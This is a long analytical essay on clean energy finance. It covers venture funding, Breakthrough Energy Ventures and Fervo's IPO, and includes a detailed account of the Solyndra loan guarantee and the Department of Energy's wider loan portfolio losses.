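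Electric vehicles are an exception, because buyers can tell one car from another and will pay extra for a brand. In 2022, van den Heuvel and Popp expected the second wave of cleantech investment to do better for this reason. They pointed to Tesla and to Nikola, an electric truck maker whose Series A investment was worth 125 times its original value when the company went public in 2020. Nikola went bankrupt in early 2025, as EnergyTech's *Energy Transition Bankruptcies and Windings* recounts. Investors who held on after the listing lost most or all of that value.

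### What public money added

Public money can replace venture money at either valley of death, so we can also test the two explanations by looking at how publicly funded companies fared. If companies mainly lacked capital, those that received public money should have succeeded.

Early grants were small, averaging about $0.7 million before a Series A. Companies that received public money within two years of launch were 21 percentage points more likely to raise a Series A, compared with about 11 points for private seed money. The public funding result may partly reflect agencies choosing better companies, although van den Heuvel and Popp partly allowed for this by including seed funding in the same calculation.

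But among clean energy companies that reached a Series A, those with an early grant were no more likely to exit than the others. Van den Heuvel and Popp cite two studies of single programmes that fit this pattern. Howell (2017) found that small business research grants from the Department of Energy made later venture funding more likely. Goldstein and colleagues (2020) found that awards from ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, did not significantly raise a company's chance of an exit. Bittle argues in *US companies are on the cusp of big climate solutions* (2026) that ARPA-E is now working. If that is right, 2020 was too early to judge the agency by exits.

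Public funding after a Series A was much larger, averaging about $15 million. Companies that received it were 19 percentage points more likely to exit than those that raised nothing more after their Series A, though this result is only weakly significant. They did about as well as companies that raised more venture money, so public investors did no worse than private ones, though private investors did badly in this field. The true effect of public money probably lies between these two comparisons, because some of the companies would have found private money without it and others would not.

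Van den Heuvel and Popp conclude that governments should create demand first, for example with a carbon price. Governments should then fund companies whose products are useful but hard to distinguish from a competitor's, because venture investors will avoid such companies even in a strong market. Van den Heuvel and Popp admit that this order is politically awkward. Democrats could not pass a carbon price in 2009 and 2010 even though they held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and legislators find it easier to spend money than to make pollution expensive.

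### A fund that could wait 20 years

Bill Gates and other wealthy investors took the opposite view, that capital was missing. In December 2016 they launched Breakthrough Energy Ventures (BEV), a $1 billion fund meant to run for 20 years, according to PBS's *Bill Gates and top investors launch $1 billion clean energy fund* (2016). Gates promised that BEV would wait longer for returns than other funds and tolerate more technical risk, Sustainable Brands reported. Two leading investors from the first wave joined the board: John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins, which had backed Nest, and Vinod Khosla, who had backed KiOR.

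A longer fund removes the pressure to sell by year ten. But to earn 10% a year, an investment must return 6.7 times the money after twenty years, compared with 2.6 times after ten. Longer funds therefore do little for companies that succeed slowly and modestly, unless the investors also accept a lower return.

BEV had no trouble raising money. Its second fund closed at $1.25 billion in 2021, according to New Private Markets, and Axios (2024) reported from a securities filing that BEV had raised $839 million for a third by mid-2024. Latitude Media puts the three funds' total at more than $3.5 billion by 2025. BEV has invested in more than 130 companies, which have together raised about ten dollars for every dollar it put in, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update* (2026).

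That ratio shows that other investors found the companies attractive, but not that anyone has made money, and the letter gives no return multiple or yearly return. In a March 2023 presentation, Cabot (2023), a BEV managing director, said that a venture fund's success usually depends on 20% of its investments, but that BEV's experience to date was "the inverse". Presumably most of the companies were then doing well on paper. But BEV had made its first investment only in December 2017, and start-ups usually take longer than five years to show whether they will succeed.

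Breakthrough Energy Ventures is an imperfect test of whether cleantech lacked patient capital, because it also screens for customers. It invests in technologies it expects to compete on cost and performance without permanent subsidies. If its funds eventually do well, its choice of markets may explain that as much as the 20-year term does.

### Fervo and the new buyers of electricity

BEV's most prominent exit so far is Fervo Energy, a Houston company that drills for geothermal heat using methods from the oil and gas industry. In May 2026 Fervo raised $1.9 billion by selling 70 million shares at $27 each, which valued the company at $8.8 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Geothermal energy developer Fervo Energy prices upsized IPO at $27* (2026). Later reports put the amount raised at $2.2 billion, probably because they include extra shares the underwriters had the option to buy.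 It was the largest clean energy listing ever, and the shares opened 35% higher, according to Blum's *The earth beneath your feet just minted a $10 billion company* (2026).

The listing would be valuable for almost any early investor. Even an 8% stake, the low end of the range that Gaddy and colleagues used, was worth about $700 million at the offering price, which is equal to most of BEV's first fund. BEV's actual stake may have been larger or smaller.

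Fervo's history gives some support to both explanations. In 2018 it joined Activate, a fellowship linked to Berkeley Lab that provides funding and laboratory space. Activate's chief executive told Axios in *Fervo's IPO is a win for climate tech community* (2026) that neither government nor private investors were funding Fervo's idea at the time. The company did lack capital at that stage. BEV and several other venture firms played important parts throughout its development, and Devon Energy, an oil and gas company, was the largest shareholder before the listing. Fervo went public about eight years after joining the fellowship, so an ordinary ten-year fund that invested early in the fund's life could have held its stake until the listing.

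Customers then helped Fervo raise the money for construction. It had contracts to sell power to Google, Southern California Edison and Shell before nine banks lent $421 million for the first phase of its large plant in Utah, according to Cleantech Group's *Fervo’s IPO Establishes Enhanced Geothermal Baselines, Presents New Competition to Fission*. If the project fails, the banks can claim only its assets, so they had to trust that it would work. Fervo could also show them a small working plant and that it had halved its drilling cost per well. Fervo now depends heavily on Google, and its prospectus lists a further agreement with Google in March 2026 as its largest single-customer risk.

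Google needs the power for its data centres. Data centre operators have become unusually eager to buy clean electricity that is available at all hours. X-Energy, a nuclear company that sells to the same kind of customer, raised over $1 billion in a listing in April 2026, according to Volo Earth Ventures (2026). Heatmap's *How AI Split Climate Tech in Two* (2026) asked Gabriel Kra, whose firm Prelude Ventures had backed Fervo, whether the two listings reflected this demand more than general enthusiasm for cleantech. Kra did not dispute it, and called the growth in electricity demand the largest in about a century.

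An old reactor at Three Mile Island shows the effect of a new customer. Its owners shut it in 2019 because it could not compete on price. Five years later, Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years, and the owners are restarting it. Rozmaryn (2026) points out in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* that the same reactor had found a new buyer.

Investment in clean energy companies has followed customer demand. Rozmaryn cites PitchBook data showing that specialist climate funds are on track to raise less than $1 billion in 2026, down from more than $10 billion in 2021. Yet investment in clean energy start-ups reached a three-year high in 2025, according to Sightline Climate, as general investors and corporate buyers stepped in. This supports van den Heuvel and Popp's view that demand attracts capital, although here it came from private companies rather than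 a carbon price. That demand is also narrow, since a data centre boom does little for companies that make clean cement or remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### The second wave's failures

The second wave had far more specialist money than the first, and by 2024 more than 160 funds concentrated on climate technology. Michael Sachse and Jim Kapsis, two former Opower executives writing in Latitude Media that year, thought there was too much early-stage money for the number of good companies. Exits were rare. Many of the companies that did go public had merged with a listed shell company, a shortcut that was popular when interest rates were very low. Nearly all of those had lost 70% or more of their value.

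The failures of 2024 are hard to blame on a shortage of capital alone. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, raised over $6 billion from investors and borrowed billions more before filing for bankruptcy in November. Volkswagen and BMW were among its shareholders, and carmakers were buying plenty of batteries. Wesoff attributes the bankruptcy to Northvolt's inability to match Chinese producers on price in a low-margin business.

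Ambri, a battery company based on research at MIT, had patient investors, including Gates and Khosla's firm. It raised more than $200 million but still went bankrupt in May 2024, and Gates and others bought its assets at auction. Swell Energy planned to combine home solar panels and batteries into virtual power plants, so it needed no factory. It raised more than $150 million and closed that August, partly because the market for its service had barely developed. Swell fits van den Heuvel and Popp's account of digital energy companies well.

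Wesoff's list contains only failures, so it cannot show how common they were. High interest rates also hurt nearly all of these companies by making capital more expensive and discouraging customers who buy on credit.

### The loss of subsidies in 2025 and 2026

Changes in US policy then removed both customers and capital. Breakthrough Energy had lobbied for the clean energy tax credits that Congress passed in 2022. In early 2025 it closed its US policy office, and the credits lost an important defender, according to Heatmap's *The Bill Gates Era of Climate Giving Has Ended*. Later that year, Congress passed a tax law that shook the clean energy industry. TechInsights' *Electric Vehicle Start-Up Strategies* (2025) found that many electric vehicle start-ups outside China went bankrupt or cut production as governments reduced incentives and buyers turned to hybrids. These companies lost customers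 whose purchases had depended partly on policy.

Other companies lost funding. In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced $3.7 billion of cuts to clean energy and climate projects, according to a Wall Street Journal newsletter, *Climate Startups Are Pausing Operations, Cutting Staff and Entering Bankruptcy* (2025). That month Climeworks, a Swiss company that removes carbon dioxide from the air, laid off 106 people, or 22% of its staff. It had planned a large US plant with a $50 million federal grant and the possibility of $500 million more, Bloomberg's *Carbon Removal Startup Climeworks Is Cutting 22% of Staff* (2025) reported. Capital and customers are hard to separate for a company like Climeworks. Removing carbon dioxide benefits everyone rather than a particular buyer, so a government that pays for the plant is also partly a customer.

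The clearest evidence for a shortage of capital comes from companies trying to build their first large plants. Sublime Systems, which makes low-carbon cement, lost an $87 million federal grant for its first major factory. The company said the loss made it harder to raise the rest of the money, and in March 2026 it laid off two-thirds of its staff, according to Bloomberg's *Green Cement Startup Slashes Staff After Trump Cuts Support* (2026).

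Gates's group had set up a separate fund, Catalyst, for plants of this kind. The group started it in 2021 with about $1.5 billion from philanthropists, companies and governments, and hoped to attract enough other money to finance $15 billion of projects. Catalyst stopped making new investments in February 2026, after supporting ten start-ups. A spokesperson said it had spent "high hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026). Lara Pierpoint, who directs philanthropic money into climate technology at Prime Coalition, told Latitude Media that nothing else was doing the same job.

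Even at this stage, a shortage of capital is hard to distinguish from a shortage of customers. Mario Fernandez, who led Catalyst, said that infrastructure investors want a technology with a long operating record and a project with a long-term sales contract. A first plant has no operating record. Breakthrough Energy's *Deployment in Action*, written days after Fervo's listing, adds that a customer may want the product but not on terms that a lender will accept. For example, a cement buyer used to ordering a few months ahead may refuse to sign a ten-year contract, leaving the start-up unable to borrow even though the buyer wants its cement.

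## Solyndra: from loan application to bankruptcy

In September 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra, a solar panel maker in Fremont, California, to build a full-size factory. Two years later Solyndra went bankrupt, and the government lost nearly all of the money it had paid out.

Four failures contributed to the loss. Solyndra bet that silicon panels would stay expensive. Officials hurried their reviews of the loan. Solyndra misled them about its sales, according to the department's inspector general, though a lawyer for the former chief executive denies it. And the department kept paying out the loan after clear signs of trouble. These failures call for different remedies, so it matters how much of the loss each one caused.

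### A panel designed for expensive silicon

Most solar panels are flat and made of silicon. Solyndra, which started in 2005, made panels from rows of tubes. Each tube had a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, the same materials Nanosolar used. The company designed the panels for flat commercial roofs, where the tubes could collect light from every direction, including light reflected from the roof. The panels also caught less wind, which Solyndra said made them simpler and cheaper to install.

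Solyndra's film contained no polysilicon, the purified silicon in ordinary panels, which was scarce when the company began. An ordinary panel needs about 6.5 grams of it per watt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011). At the peak price of about $460 a kilogram in early 2008, an ordinary panel needed nearly $3 of polysilicon per watt. Then new polysilicon plants opened, and from early 2009 the price was roughly $50 to $70 a kilogram, or less than 50 cents a watt. Solyndra had therefore lost most of its advantage in material costs before the government signed the loan guarantee.

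Solyndra also argued that customers would pay more for its panels because they cost less to install. That is reasonable in principle, since a building's owner pays for both the panels and the installation. If Solyndra's design saved $1.50 a watt on installation, its panels could cost $1.50 a watt more than silicon panels that worked equally well.

Solyndra once expected its panels to sell for about $1.50 a watt more than silicon panels, according to government emails quoted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Solyndra Failure* (2012). The committee's Republican majority wrote the report to criticise the Obama administration, but it draws on many internal documents. In 2008, when silicon panels sold for $3.50 a watt, that premium would have let Solyndra charge about $5. By November 2010, officials put the premium at only 60 to 70 cents. Silicon panels sold for about $1.75 that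 year, so Solyndra could charge about $2.40. In August 2011, when silicon panels sold for about $1.15, the same premium would have let it charge about $1.80.

Solyndra's costs were much higher than any of these prices. Around 2009 and 2010 it sold panels for $3.24 a watt, and an outside analyst estimated that they cost more than $6 a watt to make. The company expected a larger factory to lower costs, but it told the department that it could not demonstrate the savings until it reached commercial production. Like KiOR's fuel plant, the factory was therefore an expensive test of whether costs would fall. Even the price Solyndra later hoped to reach, $2.00 to $2.35 a watt, was too high for the market of August 2011.

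Worldwide solar installations rose from 6.2 gigawatts in 2008 to 16.6 gigawatts in 2010, but by then factories could make 27 gigawatts of solar cells a year. Scientific American's *Solyndra* reported that Chinese manufacturers had received more than $34 billion in credit lines from a state bank, and that Energy Secretary Steven Chu blamed Chinese subsidies and weaker European demand for the collapse. Solyndra depended heavily on Europe. As of December 2009, European developers accounted for 71% of the value of its announced supply agreements, and several European governments were reducing their solar subsidies.

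The fall in solar panel prices that ruined Solyndra also helped the wider solar industry. In the Inside Climate News article *Solyndra Shakeout Seen as a Sign of Success for Wider Solar Market*, GTM Research analyst Shayle Kann called it "fundamentally a good thing" because it would bring in new buyers. The government wanted cheap solar power but had lent money to a company that needed ordinary solar panels to stay expensive.

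### How the 2009 stimulus changed the terms

Solyndra first applied in December 2006, in response to the Department of Energy's call for proposals under section 1703, the permanent loan guarantee programme. The department received 143 proposals and asked for 16 full applications. It had to build the programme from nothing, and in early 2008 the loan office had four federal employees. Solyndra submitted its full application in May 2008.

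Under section 1703, Solyndra would have had to pay the credit subsidy cost, which is the government's expected loss on the guarantee. In February 2009 Congress passed a stimulus law that added section 1705, under which taxpayers paid this cost. Congress ultimately provided $2.435 billion to cover the cost, and the department guaranteed about $16.15 billion of loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Solar Projects* (2011). At that average of about 15 cents per dollar guaranteed, section 1705 saved Solyndra roughly $81 million.

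The change made loans affordable for young companies, but it also removed an incentive to reduce risk, because a borrower that covers the expected loss itself pays less if its project is safer. Steve Isakowitz, then the department's chief financial officer, told the House committee's staff that once taxpayers covered this cost, the department could ensure borrowers had something to lose only by requiring investors to put in their own money. Solyndra wanted investors to provide 20% of the factory's cost, and the department wanted more. In the final deal, investors contributed $198 million of the project's $733 million cost, and the loan covered the remaining 73%.

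Section 1705 projects also had to begin construction by 30 September 2011, so the department needed to approve loans quickly.

A factory like Solyndra's was a difficult project for any lender. According to the Congressional Research Service, a solar power plant can usually sign a contract to sell its electricity at agreed prices for 20 to 25 years, which gives the lender a fairly predictable income, but a solar factory has to sell its panels at whatever price the market will pay.

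In a November 2010 email to a reporter, Ronald Klain, the vice president's chief of staff, described the government's problem of finding "Goldilocks projects", which were too risky for banks but safe enough to repay their loans. He gave Solyndra as an example of a borrower with a decent chance of not repaying.

### Reviews with a deadline

The Bush administration had hoped to approve a first loan before it left office in January 2009. On 9 January the loan office's credit committee sent Solyndra's application back as premature. The committee wanted an independent market study and more detail on how much the parent company would support the project, since the borrower was a subsidiary set up to build the factory.

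Chu, who took over as energy secretary that month, told the loan office to work faster. On 12 March the same committee members approved the loan unanimously, but listed eleven questions for staff to answer. Staff had answered only one by 17 March, when a more senior board approved the loan after discussing it for just over an hour. The House committee argues that officials chose the dates to suit a planned speech by President Obama. Matt Rogers, an adviser to Chu, told the House committee's staff that the two schedules were separate, although he had linked them in his emails.

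The law also required the department to consult the Treasury. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012) found that Treasury staff completed their review in about one day so that the department could issue a press release. The staff thought the loan should cover 65% of the project, which would have reduced it to about $476 million. They also preferred a partial guarantee. That might have helped more, because a private bank with its own money at risk would have had a strong reason to check Solyndra's claims.

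The Treasury obtained neither change. One official wrote afterwards that "the train really has left the station on this deal." Treasury officials later told the inspector general that they had enough time and that the Energy Department had addressed their concerns, but they had kept no record of its answers. Energy officials believed they had already consulted the Treasury, because staff at its Federal Financing Bank had commented on an earlier draft. Neither the law nor the regulations defined consultation, and the inspector general could not say whether this consultation met the requirement.

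As the last check, the White House budget office had to approve the estimate of the credit subsidy cost. It began its review on 25 August, after the White House and the department had scheduled a ceremony for 4 September. The review took nine days, compared with an average of 28 for later loans.

Budget staff asked for measurements comparing Solyndra's panels with ordinary ones on similar roofs, but Solyndra had only modelled results. The staff also worried about new Chinese factories. They lowered the project's credit rating by one notch and let the loan proceed.

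Kelly Colyar, who directed credit policy at the loan office, had raised another problem that month. The financial model for the subsidiary left out working capital, the money tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills. Even with that omission, it showed the subsidiary's cash falling to $62,000 in September 2011. If customers paid one day late, the cash would run out. Colleagues answered that the parent company had promised to cover any overruns, and that investors who had put in more than $1 billion would not let a short-term cash shortage stop the project. The department added working capital to the model but never modelled the parent and the subsidiary together, although the parent was to buy everything the factory made.

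The hurry made the reviews worse, but officials still identified the main risks: falling prices, Chinese competition, unproven performance and a shortage of cash. A longer review might have given them better evidence for these doubts. It is less clear that they would have stopped the loan, because they usually responded to doubts by lowering the credit rating. A lower rating increased a cost that Solyndra would have paid under section 1703, but that taxpayers paid under section 1705.

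### What Solyndra said about its customers

Solyndra told the Department of Energy that it had firm sales contracts. In later filings for a planned stock market listing, it described "framework agreements", under which customers did not have to buy anything until they placed an order. The department's inspector general noticed the difference and began an investigation in 2010, according to Power Magazine's *OIG*.

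After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) concluded that some Solyndra officials had at best been reckless and at worst deliberately deceived the department.

The main evidence concerns four contracts that Solyndra told the department in late 2008 would bring in more than $1.4 billion over five years. At least one of the four customers had already told Solyndra it would buy no more panels without a large discount. Solyndra's own forecasts showed that its customers wanted to buy over $700 million less than their contracts stated, as Fehrenbacher (2015) recounts in *Why the Solyndra mistake is still important to remember*. One customer told investigators that Solyndra had verbally assured him his company would not have to buy the full amount.

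The same information reached the outside firms whose advice the department relied on. R.W. Beck, an engineering company, wrote in its market study that firm contracts supported Solyndra's financial model. By the time it finished the study, Solyndra had offered all four customers lower prices, according to the Associated Press' *Solyndra misrepresented facts to get loan guarantee*. An official at the rating agency Fitch said he had asked Solyndra about price concessions and that the company had told him there were none. Fitch would have given the project a lower rating if it had known about them.

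The Washington Times reported that the inspector general also found Solyndra had knowingly overstated, by as much as 65%, the premium it could charge for easier installation. The overstatement affected every revenue forecast in the application.

Officials and their advisers missed several chances to discover the problem with Solyndra's sales contracts. One consultant learned that an amendment had in effect freed a customer from having to buy more panels, but played it down and later wrote that the customer still had to buy more than $300 million worth. Solyndra also gave the department a spreadsheet that might have revealed the problem to a careful reader, according to Government Executive's *Energy Report* (2015).

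The clearest warning came about a week before the loan closed, when a loan office employee emailed two senior loan officials about another report by the department, which forecast that rooftop solar systems would cost $2.50 a watt in 2015. Solyndra's product was projected to cost $3.19, about 28% more. The inspector general said that this should have raised serious questions about whether Solyndra could repay the loan. The comparison did not depend on Solyndra's claims about its contracts, so the department could have acted on it even if every sales figure was false.

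Miles Ehrlich, a lawyer for Solyndra's former chief executive, Chris Gronet, rejected the findings. He said that Solyndra's executives had been completely truthful and that three federal prosecutors' offices had examined the same allegations and rejected them. He said the company failed because China unexpectedly dumped subsidised panels on the market. The Justice Department did decline to bring charges. It told Power Magazine that, in deciding, it had considered whether the conduct was a federal offence and whether the evidence could secure a conviction.

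The decision not to prosecute shows that prosecutors did not expect to win a criminal case, but it leaves open whether the department had an accurate picture of Solyndra's sales. The inspector general's evidence on that point is fairly strong, because some of it comes from the company's own forecasts and its filing with the securities regulator. However, The Washington Times (2012) described an earlier report to the bankruptcy court, which found that no material funds had been diverted and that the department had "sufficient information" to understand the risks.

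Both sides could be largely right, since the misleading contracts help explain why Solyndra got the loan, and cheap panels why it couldn't repay. Ehrlich's claim that the Chinese competition was unexpected is less convincing, because Fitch had warned in August 2009 that panel makers were under "extreme competitive pressures", and the budget staff had mentioned new Chinese factories before the loan closed.

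### Payments after the warnings

The government paid out the loan in instalments as construction went on, so it had opportunities to stop. The table shows how much it had paid as Solyndra's problems became clearer. The September 2010 figure is the November total minus the October and November payments.

| Date | Solyndra's condition | Total paid by then |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Its auditors doubted that it could stay in business | $286 million |
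| End of September 2010 | It was using up $15 million of cash a month | $390 million |
| End of November 2010 | It would have run out of cash without further loan payments | $440 million |
| September 2011 | Bankrupt | $528 million |

Jonathan Silver, who ran the loan office, said that young companies often received such warnings from auditors. The department's head of risk management did not consider them routine. Silver also admitted to Isakowitz that the office was not monitoring Solyndra well enough to know whether its finances were getting worse.

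In June 2010 Solyndra cancelled a stock market listing meant to raise $300 million, and its existing shareholders put in $175 million instead. The department continued to consider a second guarantee, of $469 million, until October. By then a consultant had reported that Solyndra's costs were too high for it to compete in the long run, and the department had cut the project's credit rating to CCC. Solyndra planned to announce layoffs in late October, but according to an investor's email, the department asked it to wait until after the November elections. Chu later said he had not known of the request and would not have approved it.

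Solyndra said it needed another $150 million. Goldman Sachs approached about 30 potential strategic investors, and they all declined. That left the existing shareholders, the largest of which was Argonaut, which invested for George Kaiser's foundation. Kaiser, a billionaire, had raised money for Obama's 2008 campaign.

Argonaut's negotiator first pressed the government to write off $335 million of its loan. He reported that the department's negotiator agreed a reduction made economic sense but called it politically impossible. In December 2010, she instead offered that if Argonaut and another investor, Madrone, put in $75 million, they would get that money back before the government received anything in a liquidation. The two sides completed the restructuring in February 2011.

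A simplified example shows what the department was risking. Suppose that at the end of November 2010 Solyndra's assets would have sold for $100 million, all of it payable to the government. The government had paid out $440 million, so it would have lost $340 million. Now suppose the government paid the remaining $95 million, the company failed anyway, and the assets again sold for $100 million. The investors would take the first $75 million, leaving the government with $25 million and a loss of $510 million. If Solyndra recovered, it would repay everything. Ignoring interest, the rescue is worth trying only if the chance of recovery is better than one in three.

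The department could defend the rescue by citing a one-in-three chance of full repayment, since a closed company would certainly not repay in full. But with a CCC rating, costs far above market prices and no outside investor willing to join, that estimate looks optimistic. The House committee found that the department's analysis did not show that the rescue would recover more than immediate liquidation would.

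The rescue was also legally doubtful. The 2005 law that created the programme barred the department from putting the government's claim behind those of other lenders. The committee's majority said the restructuring plainly broke this rule, while the department argued it was allowed. The Treasury's inspector general found that nobody had consulted the Treasury this time, and that Treasury officials were unsure whether the regulations required consultation.

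In June 2011 the department conditionally approved another guarantee, for a plan to put solar panels on warehouse roofs. Solyndra was the only supplier for the first phase. The government would therefore have helped finance a customer of a company that already owed it more than $500 million.

If the department had stopped paying out the loan when the auditors issued their warning in March 2010, it would have kept about $242 million. Stopping at the end of November would have kept about $88 million and avoided putting the investors' $75 million first in line for repayment. These figures are upper limits on the savings, because stopping in March would have left a half-built factory that might have been worth very little.

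### What the government got back

Solyndra asked for help again in August 2011. Officials discussed a second restructuring that would have further lowered the government's priority for repayment, but the department decided not to provide more money. On 31 August the company stopped production and laid off about 1,100 people, blaming the economy and the solar market in an announcement quoted by the American Ceramic Society. It filed for bankruptcy on 6 September.

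By July 2011 Solyndra had sold about 100 megawatts of panels. It had raised over $1.5 billion, including the government loan, which was about $15 for every watt sold. Nanosolar, another expensive failure, had raised about $8 for every watt it made.

The department's inspector general put the taxpayers' loss at more than $500 million. If that figure accounts for money recovered in the bankruptcy, the government got back at most $28 million, or about 5 percent, of the $528 million it had paid.

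In August 2009 Fitch had estimated that lenders would recover 89% after a default, which implied a loss of about $59 million on a $535 million loan. The project's rating of BB−, which Fitch classes as speculative, showed that Solyndra might default, but the recovery estimate understated how much the government could lose. Giving the investors priority in repayment explains at most $75 million of the difference between the estimated and actual losses. Most of the rest probably reflects the low value of the factory, which was designed for one unusual product. Cheap silicon panels had made that product, and the equipment for making it, much less valuable to any buyer.

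## The rest of the loan portfolio: Tesla, Fisker and the other defaults

A lender expects some borrowers to fail, so Solyndra's bankruptcy alone doesn't show whether the Department of Energy lent badly. The total cost of the department's loans is a better test. In April 2015, GAO counted 34 loans and guarantees worth about $28 billion, supporting 30 projects. Five borrowers had defaulted by then.

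As of November 2014, the department expected the portfolio to cost taxpayers $2.21 billion over its lifetime. This figure, a credit subsidy cost, allows for the interest borrowers will pay and the chance of more defaults. The five defaults accounted for $807 million, and the other $1.40 billion was a forecast for the 29 loans that had not defaulted. Running the two loan programmes cost another $312 million between 2008 and 2014, of which borrowers' fees covered about $196 million.

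The expected cost came to about 10 cents for each dollar paid out. The department's first estimates were twice as high, about $4.5 billion in total, but nearly all the decrease came from a single loan.

### Ford's recovery and the $5 billion "profit"

Besides guaranteeing loans for energy projects, the department lent directly to companies making fuel-efficient vehicles. Between 2009 and 2011 it made five of these loans, to Ford, Nissan and the start-ups Tesla, Fisker and Vehicle Production Group. The department first expected to lose an average of 39 cents per dollar on them, or $3.16 billion. By November 2014 it expected to lose only $404 million, although Fisker and Vehicle Production Group had defaulted.

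GAO attributes most of the $2.76 billion fall in expected cost to a much better credit rating on one loan, which it doesn't name. It must be Ford's $5.9 billion loan, because the other four loans together came to less than $2.2 billion. For example, if a lender expected to lose half of a $5.9 billion loan and the borrower's recovery cut the expected loss to 2%, the expected cost would fall from $2.95 billion to $118 million. The two vehicle defaults cost only $190 million.

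Ford's recovery is poor evidence that the department was good at choosing start-ups. The expected cost of the energy loan guarantees rose from $1.33 billion to $1.81 billion. Three defaults added more than $551 million, while the expected cost of the other 26 guarantees fell by about $70 million.

In November 2014 the department said that it had earned $810 million in interest and expected to earn $5 billion over the life of the loans. Several news outlets reported the $5 billion as profit, but the department has to pay interest too, because it borrows most of the money it lends from the Treasury's bank. If it borrows $100 million for a year at 3.5% and lends it at 4%, it earns $4 million in interest but keeps only $500,000.

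The same comparison of income with losses appeared elsewhere. PV Tech's *Solyndra who?* described the programme as "back in black" because its earnings exceeded $780 million of losses. In a presentation for investors, the Department of Energy (2024) set $5.3 billion of interest and fees against $1.0 billion of losses. A footnote in the Department's *Annual Portfolio Status Report Fiscal Year 2023* explains that the report's interest figure does not account for what the Treasury paid to borrow the money.

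### How much each default cost

The department had committed about $1.53 billion to the five borrowers that defaulted, but had paid out less than 60% of it. By late 2014 it had recovered more than $58 million.

At the department's request, GAO did not publish the cost of individual loans, but its totals for each technology allow rough estimates by subtraction. The estimate for Fisker's loan also uses a figure from the Center for Public Integrity (2013), a news organisation, which put the Tesla and Fisker loans at $1 billion combined. The last column of the table gives the net cost expected as of November 2014.

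| Borrower | Product | Committed | Paid out | Expected net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solyndra | Solar panels | $535 million | $528 million | $591 million, including Abound |
| Abound Solar | Solar panels | About $400 million | $68 million | Included with Solyndra |
| Beacon Power | Electricity storage | $43 million | About $39 million | About $26 million |
| Fisker | Plug-in hybrid cars | A little over $500 million | Less than $240 million | $190 million, including Vehicle Production Group |
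| Vehicle Production Group | Wheelchair-accessible vehicles | About $50 million | Up to $49 million | Included with Fisker |

Paying a loan in instalments limits the loss only if the lender stops in time. The department had committed more than $600 million that it never paid out, nearly all of it to Abound and Fisker. Solyndra received all but $7 million of its loan.

Even with Abound, the department was slow to act. The DOE Inspector General (2014) found that Abound's panels could spark or catch fire. The department let the project continue without resolving a disagreement between its independent engineer and a solar expert about the company's technical problems. *Study Chides U.S. Over Loan Default by Solar Business* (Wald, 2014) reported the inspector general's conclusion that the department should have seen long before the loss that Abound was becoming less likely to repay. Still, the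 department lost $68 million on a loan that could have cost it about $400 million.

The department reacted late partly because it began lending before it had a working system for monitoring borrowers. GAO examined ten of the loans in 2014 and found that the department had paid out more than $4.7 billion on them before August 2011, when it began writing regular credit reports. For two loans already in trouble, the department never prepared the formal rescue plan that its policy required.

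Beacon Power stored electricity in spinning flywheels at Stephentown, New York, to keep the grid steady. After Beacon defaulted, the department restructured the guarantee, and the plant kept running and making loan payments. By the estimates in the table, the department could expect to recover about a third of its money, compared with almost nothing from Solyndra. A working storage plant is useful to a new owner, unlike Solyndra's specialised factory.

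Vehicle Production Group, a Miami company, planned vehicles that ran on compressed natural gas. The department auctioned its loans to Vehicle Production Group and Fisker in 2013. The buyer of the Vehicle Production Group loan restructured the company, while Fisker went bankrupt.

### Why signed customers mattered

None of the five borrowers that defaulted had a long-term sales contract. Such contracts covered 21 of the 30 projects, usually for 20 or 25 years, and none of those 21 had defaulted by November 2014. The other nine were evidently the three solar panel makers, Beacon and the five vehicle makers. One panel maker, 1366 Technologies, had not received any money, and only Ford, Nissan and Tesla avoided default among the remaining eight.

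The table shows how much the department expected to lose on each type of project when it made the loans. A negative figure is an expected gain.

| Type of project | Projects | Defaults by November 2014 | Expected loss per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 0 | −$4.20 |
| Wind power | 4 | 0 | $3.50 |
| Geothermal power | 3 | 0 | $7.20 |
| Biomass, transmission and storage | 3 | 1 | $9.60 |
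| Solar power | 11 | 0 | $12.50 |
| Solar panel manufacturing | 3 | 2 | $16.80 |
| Vehicle manufacturing | 5 | 2 | $39.00 |

Because the solar plants had already agreed prices for their electricity, the fall in panel prices that ruined Solyndra did little harm to them.

The contracts probably weren't the only reason the power plants did well. Under section 1705, the department could guarantee loans for proven technology, which made many of the plants safer to begin with. A utility is also unlikely to sign a 20-year contract with a project it expects to fail. The department knew that the five projects that defaulted were risky, and had rated three of them CCC+, one B and one B+.

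The government still greatly underestimated the risk of lending to Solyndra. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Credit Supplement* (2026) groups loans by year, and the amount paid out under section 1705 for 2009 matches what Solyndra received. The original estimate for that year was a loss of $7.57 per $100 lent, or about $40 million on Solyndra. This was well below the $12.50 average for solar power plants, which had signed customers. GAO puts the average original estimate for section 1705 guarantees at $11.40 per $100, which would have implied a loss of about $60 million on Solyndra. The current estimate for the 2009 lending is a loss of $97.44 per $100.

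A sales contract gives a power plant a customer, but the customer pays only if the plant delivers electricity. Tonopah Solar Energy had a long-term contract to sell a Nevada utility the electricity from a plant that stored the sun's heat in molten salt. The plant had repeated technical failures, the utility ended the contract, and the company went bankrupt in 2020.

### Losses recorded since 2014

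By September 2023 the Department of Energy's actual and estimated losses had reached $1.03 billion, or 3.1% of the money it had paid out. Recorded losses rose by $232 million in the 2021 financial year, probably mostly because of Tonopah. The department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) put losses on the energy guarantees at nearly $1 billion, or 3% of the money paid out. The vehicle programme still had only two defaults that led to losses.

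These percentages make the early lending look safer than it was, because the department keeps adding new loans that have had little time to fail. It had already paid out $10.5 billion on vehicle loans from the 2025 financial year alone. If a lender loses $5 million on its first $100 million of loans and then lends another $100 million, its loss rate immediately drops from 5% to 2.5%, although the old loans have done no better.

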